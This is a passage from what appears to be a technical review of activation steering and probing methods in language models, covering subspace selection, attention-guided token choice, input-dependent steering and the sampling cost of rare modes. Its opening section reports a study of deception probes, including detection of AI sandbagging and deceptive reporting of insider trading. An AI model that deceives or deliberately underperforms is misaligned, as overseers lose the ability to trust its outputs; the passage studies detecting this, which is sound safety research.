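Another repair keeps a single direction but limits the information available to the probe. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They first found the top 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the activations vary most.

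One experiment estimated how good a probe could be by choosing components based on their performance on labelled examples from the test domain, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-play. About 15 components were enough to come close to the performance of a probe trained directly on the test domain. The components that an ordinary role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

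They then tried to find suitable components without any test data. For each component, a judge model read the eight training examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. One highly rated component contrasted denial or deflection with giving details. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs:

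| Test domain | AUC with all activations | AUC with the judge's 19 components | AUC with components chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The judge's selection closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable transfer for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. A third domain was uninformative because the original probe already did well there. The judge gave a low rating of 3 to a component about medical leave and project updates that had helped in two domains, so a description based on role-play examples may not reveal everything that transfers.

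The sandbagging result suggests that narrow training explains more of this failure than the 0.606 alone indicates. Once the researchers knew which components to use, a single direction fitted on role-play examples alone reached an AUC of 0.832. But they needed sandbagging examples to find those components, and the study covers one model and one training dataset.

### Choosing tokens by attention

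Some examples weaken an average because the concept is barely active in them. An instruction to play someone afraid of snakes strongly affects an answer about one's greatest fear but hardly changes an answer about the colour of the sky. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses attention to account for this difference.

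They put a prefix that evokes the concept before half of their prompts. At each layer, they record activations at the token that pays most attention to the prefix, choosing from four formatting tokens that end every prompt. They also replace the usual label of 1 for every prompt with the prefix by the total attention that token pays to it:

$$y_p = \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} A_{t,j}(p)$$

where $A_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention from the chosen token $t$ to prefix token $j$ in prompt $p$. Prompts without the prefix keep a label of 0. The fitted direction therefore depends more on prompts where the prefix seems to matter.

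In tests on 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier method that always used the same token steered 49.3% of concepts successfully. Choosing the token by attention raised this to 78.2%, and adding the graded labels raised it above 90%. A different fixed token would have reached 61.3%, so part of the first gain came from the earlier method's poor choice of token. The best token also depended on the kind of concept. The earlier method's token worked for 99% of moods but only about 10% of fears.

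These results support the view that many steering failures come from how researchers build the vector. But the method still produces one direction per layer, and success rates for whole concepts don't show how many individual inputs move the wrong way.

### Steering that depends on the input

Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds a steering vector only in suitable contexts. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains that CAST adds the vector only if the current activation's cosine similarity to a second vector, which represents the condition, exceeds a threshold. This can protect inputs that the steering vector would harm, but it cannot steer them correctly.

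Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead compute the strength from the activation:

$$h' = h + (c^\top h + c_0)\, d$$

Training fits $c$ and $c_0$ on example completions and keeps the direction $d$ fixed. The strength can be negative, so this method can reverse the vector for some inputs. In one demonstration, it moved the sentiment of two fields in the same structured answer in opposite directions.

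Across 11 tasks, this method had a higher average success rate than a fixed strength in all four models tested. Another adaptive method, which scales the strength with a separate probe, did no better than a fixed strength, so adapting to the input is not enough by itself.

Varying the vector's strength also cannot change its direction, except to reverse it. In the fear example, the pooled mean has a cosine of −0.43 with the mean of the messages. Reversing the pooled mean raises the cosine to 0.43, which is still a poor match.

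*IDEEA* changes the direction itself to suit the current activation. In each selected attention head, it sorts activations with the concept into two to six clusters, does the same for activations without it, and pairs the clusters. Each pair gives a direction, and the method uses the one that fits best. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by an average of 9.9% over the best fixed method. However, it chooses the pairing that makes the directions agree most, so it may pair clusters wrongly when two modes are opposed.

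Other methods generate a new vector for each input. In the best version of *HyperSteer* (2025), a second network takes the model's activations on the prompt and a description of the desired behaviour, then produces the vector. FLAS, described in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), learns how activations should move from each point in activation space. Such methods can represent many modes, but the researcher no longer has a small set of directions to inspect.

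*MetaSteer* (2026) also makes the steering change depend on the input. As a partial check, it proposes averaging the changes for one concept and comparing the result with the ordinary steering vector. A low cosine similarity shows that the two methods disagree on average, but not that the concept needs several directions, because another fixed vector might match the changes better.

### What the repairs require and cost

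The repairs differ mainly in what the researcher has to know or collect beforehand:

| Repair | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| CARE | Concept and context labels for the training data, and the context of each new input to use the context-specific part |
| Subspace selection | Labelled data from one domain, and a description of the concept for the judge |
| Attention-guided selection | A prefix that evokes the concept |
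| CAST | Examples of the condition, and a threshold |
| Strength computed from the input | 50 to 200 labelled prompts and 10 example completions per task |
| *IDEEA* | Contrasting examples, and a number of clusters |
| *HyperSteer* | Training data covering many steering instructions |

Estimating a separate direction for each context leaves fewer examples for each estimate. At the noise level used earlier, a single difference has a cosine of 0.2 with the true direction. If every context shares that direction, the mean difference over 400 pairs has a cosine of 0.97 with it. Dividing the pairs equally among eight contexts leaves only 50 for each mean, and the cosine falls to 0.82.

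The researcher also has eight directions to validate and more chances to mistake noise for a real difference. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% in every context. With 20 test pairs per context, the lowest of the eight measured scores will average about 67%. The researcher therefore needs to confirm a low worst-context score on new pairs.

A compromise is to move the pooled vector $v$ only part of the way towards the context's own mean $v_c$:

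$$\hat d_c = v + \lambda (v_c - v), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_c}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the typical squared distance between a context's true direction and the pooled one, and $\sigma^2/n_c$ is the noise in the context's mean. With 50 pairs and true directions typically 30 degrees from the pooled one, $\lambda$ is about 0.36. At 90 degrees it is about 0.81.

Splitting the data often isn't worth the effort. When Robertson and colleagues used trial runs to decide whether to leave out inconsistent instruction pairs, the results supported doing so for only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept, and all but one of these gained at most 1.6 points. Separate directions also help only if someone knows which one to use. Natarajan and colleagues' probes for particular kinds of deception have the same problem.

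### Modes that the sample doesn't contain

All of these methods learn from examples, so a mode missing from the examples causes problems for each of them. CARE has no direction for that mode, and clustering assigns its inputs to the nearest cluster. Subspace selection may discard the relevant direction because the training activations hardly vary along it. A method that generates vectors will still produce one, but nothing in its training shows whether that vector is right. The shared direction may work in the new mode, but one can't confirm this from the sample.

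A larger sample makes it less likely that a mode is missing. If a mode has frequency $p$, the chance that $n$ independent prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and a 95% chance of including the mode at least once, the researcher needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

or about 3,000 prompts. In general, the number is roughly $3/p$.

One example is not enough to estimate a direction, and a researcher using any of the checks above could dismiss it as an outlier. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 20 examples, the researcher would need about 28,000 prompts and would then have to find the examples among them. The mean of 20 examples would still be only a rough estimate, as in the earlier 20-pair example.

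The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles real use. If a mode appears only after a long conversation, no number of short prompts will reveal it. Even a mode that appears in only 1 of every 1,000 prompts would occur about a thousand times a day in a system that handles a million prompts daily.

A measure of how unusual an input is, such as its deviation from average attention, might flag some of these cases during use, but it wouldn't show how the model represents the concept in them. A researcher who already suspects a particular context needs far fewer prompts if they are written for that context. Twenty pairs written this way give as many examples as about 28,000 random prompts, as long as they put the model into the same mode.
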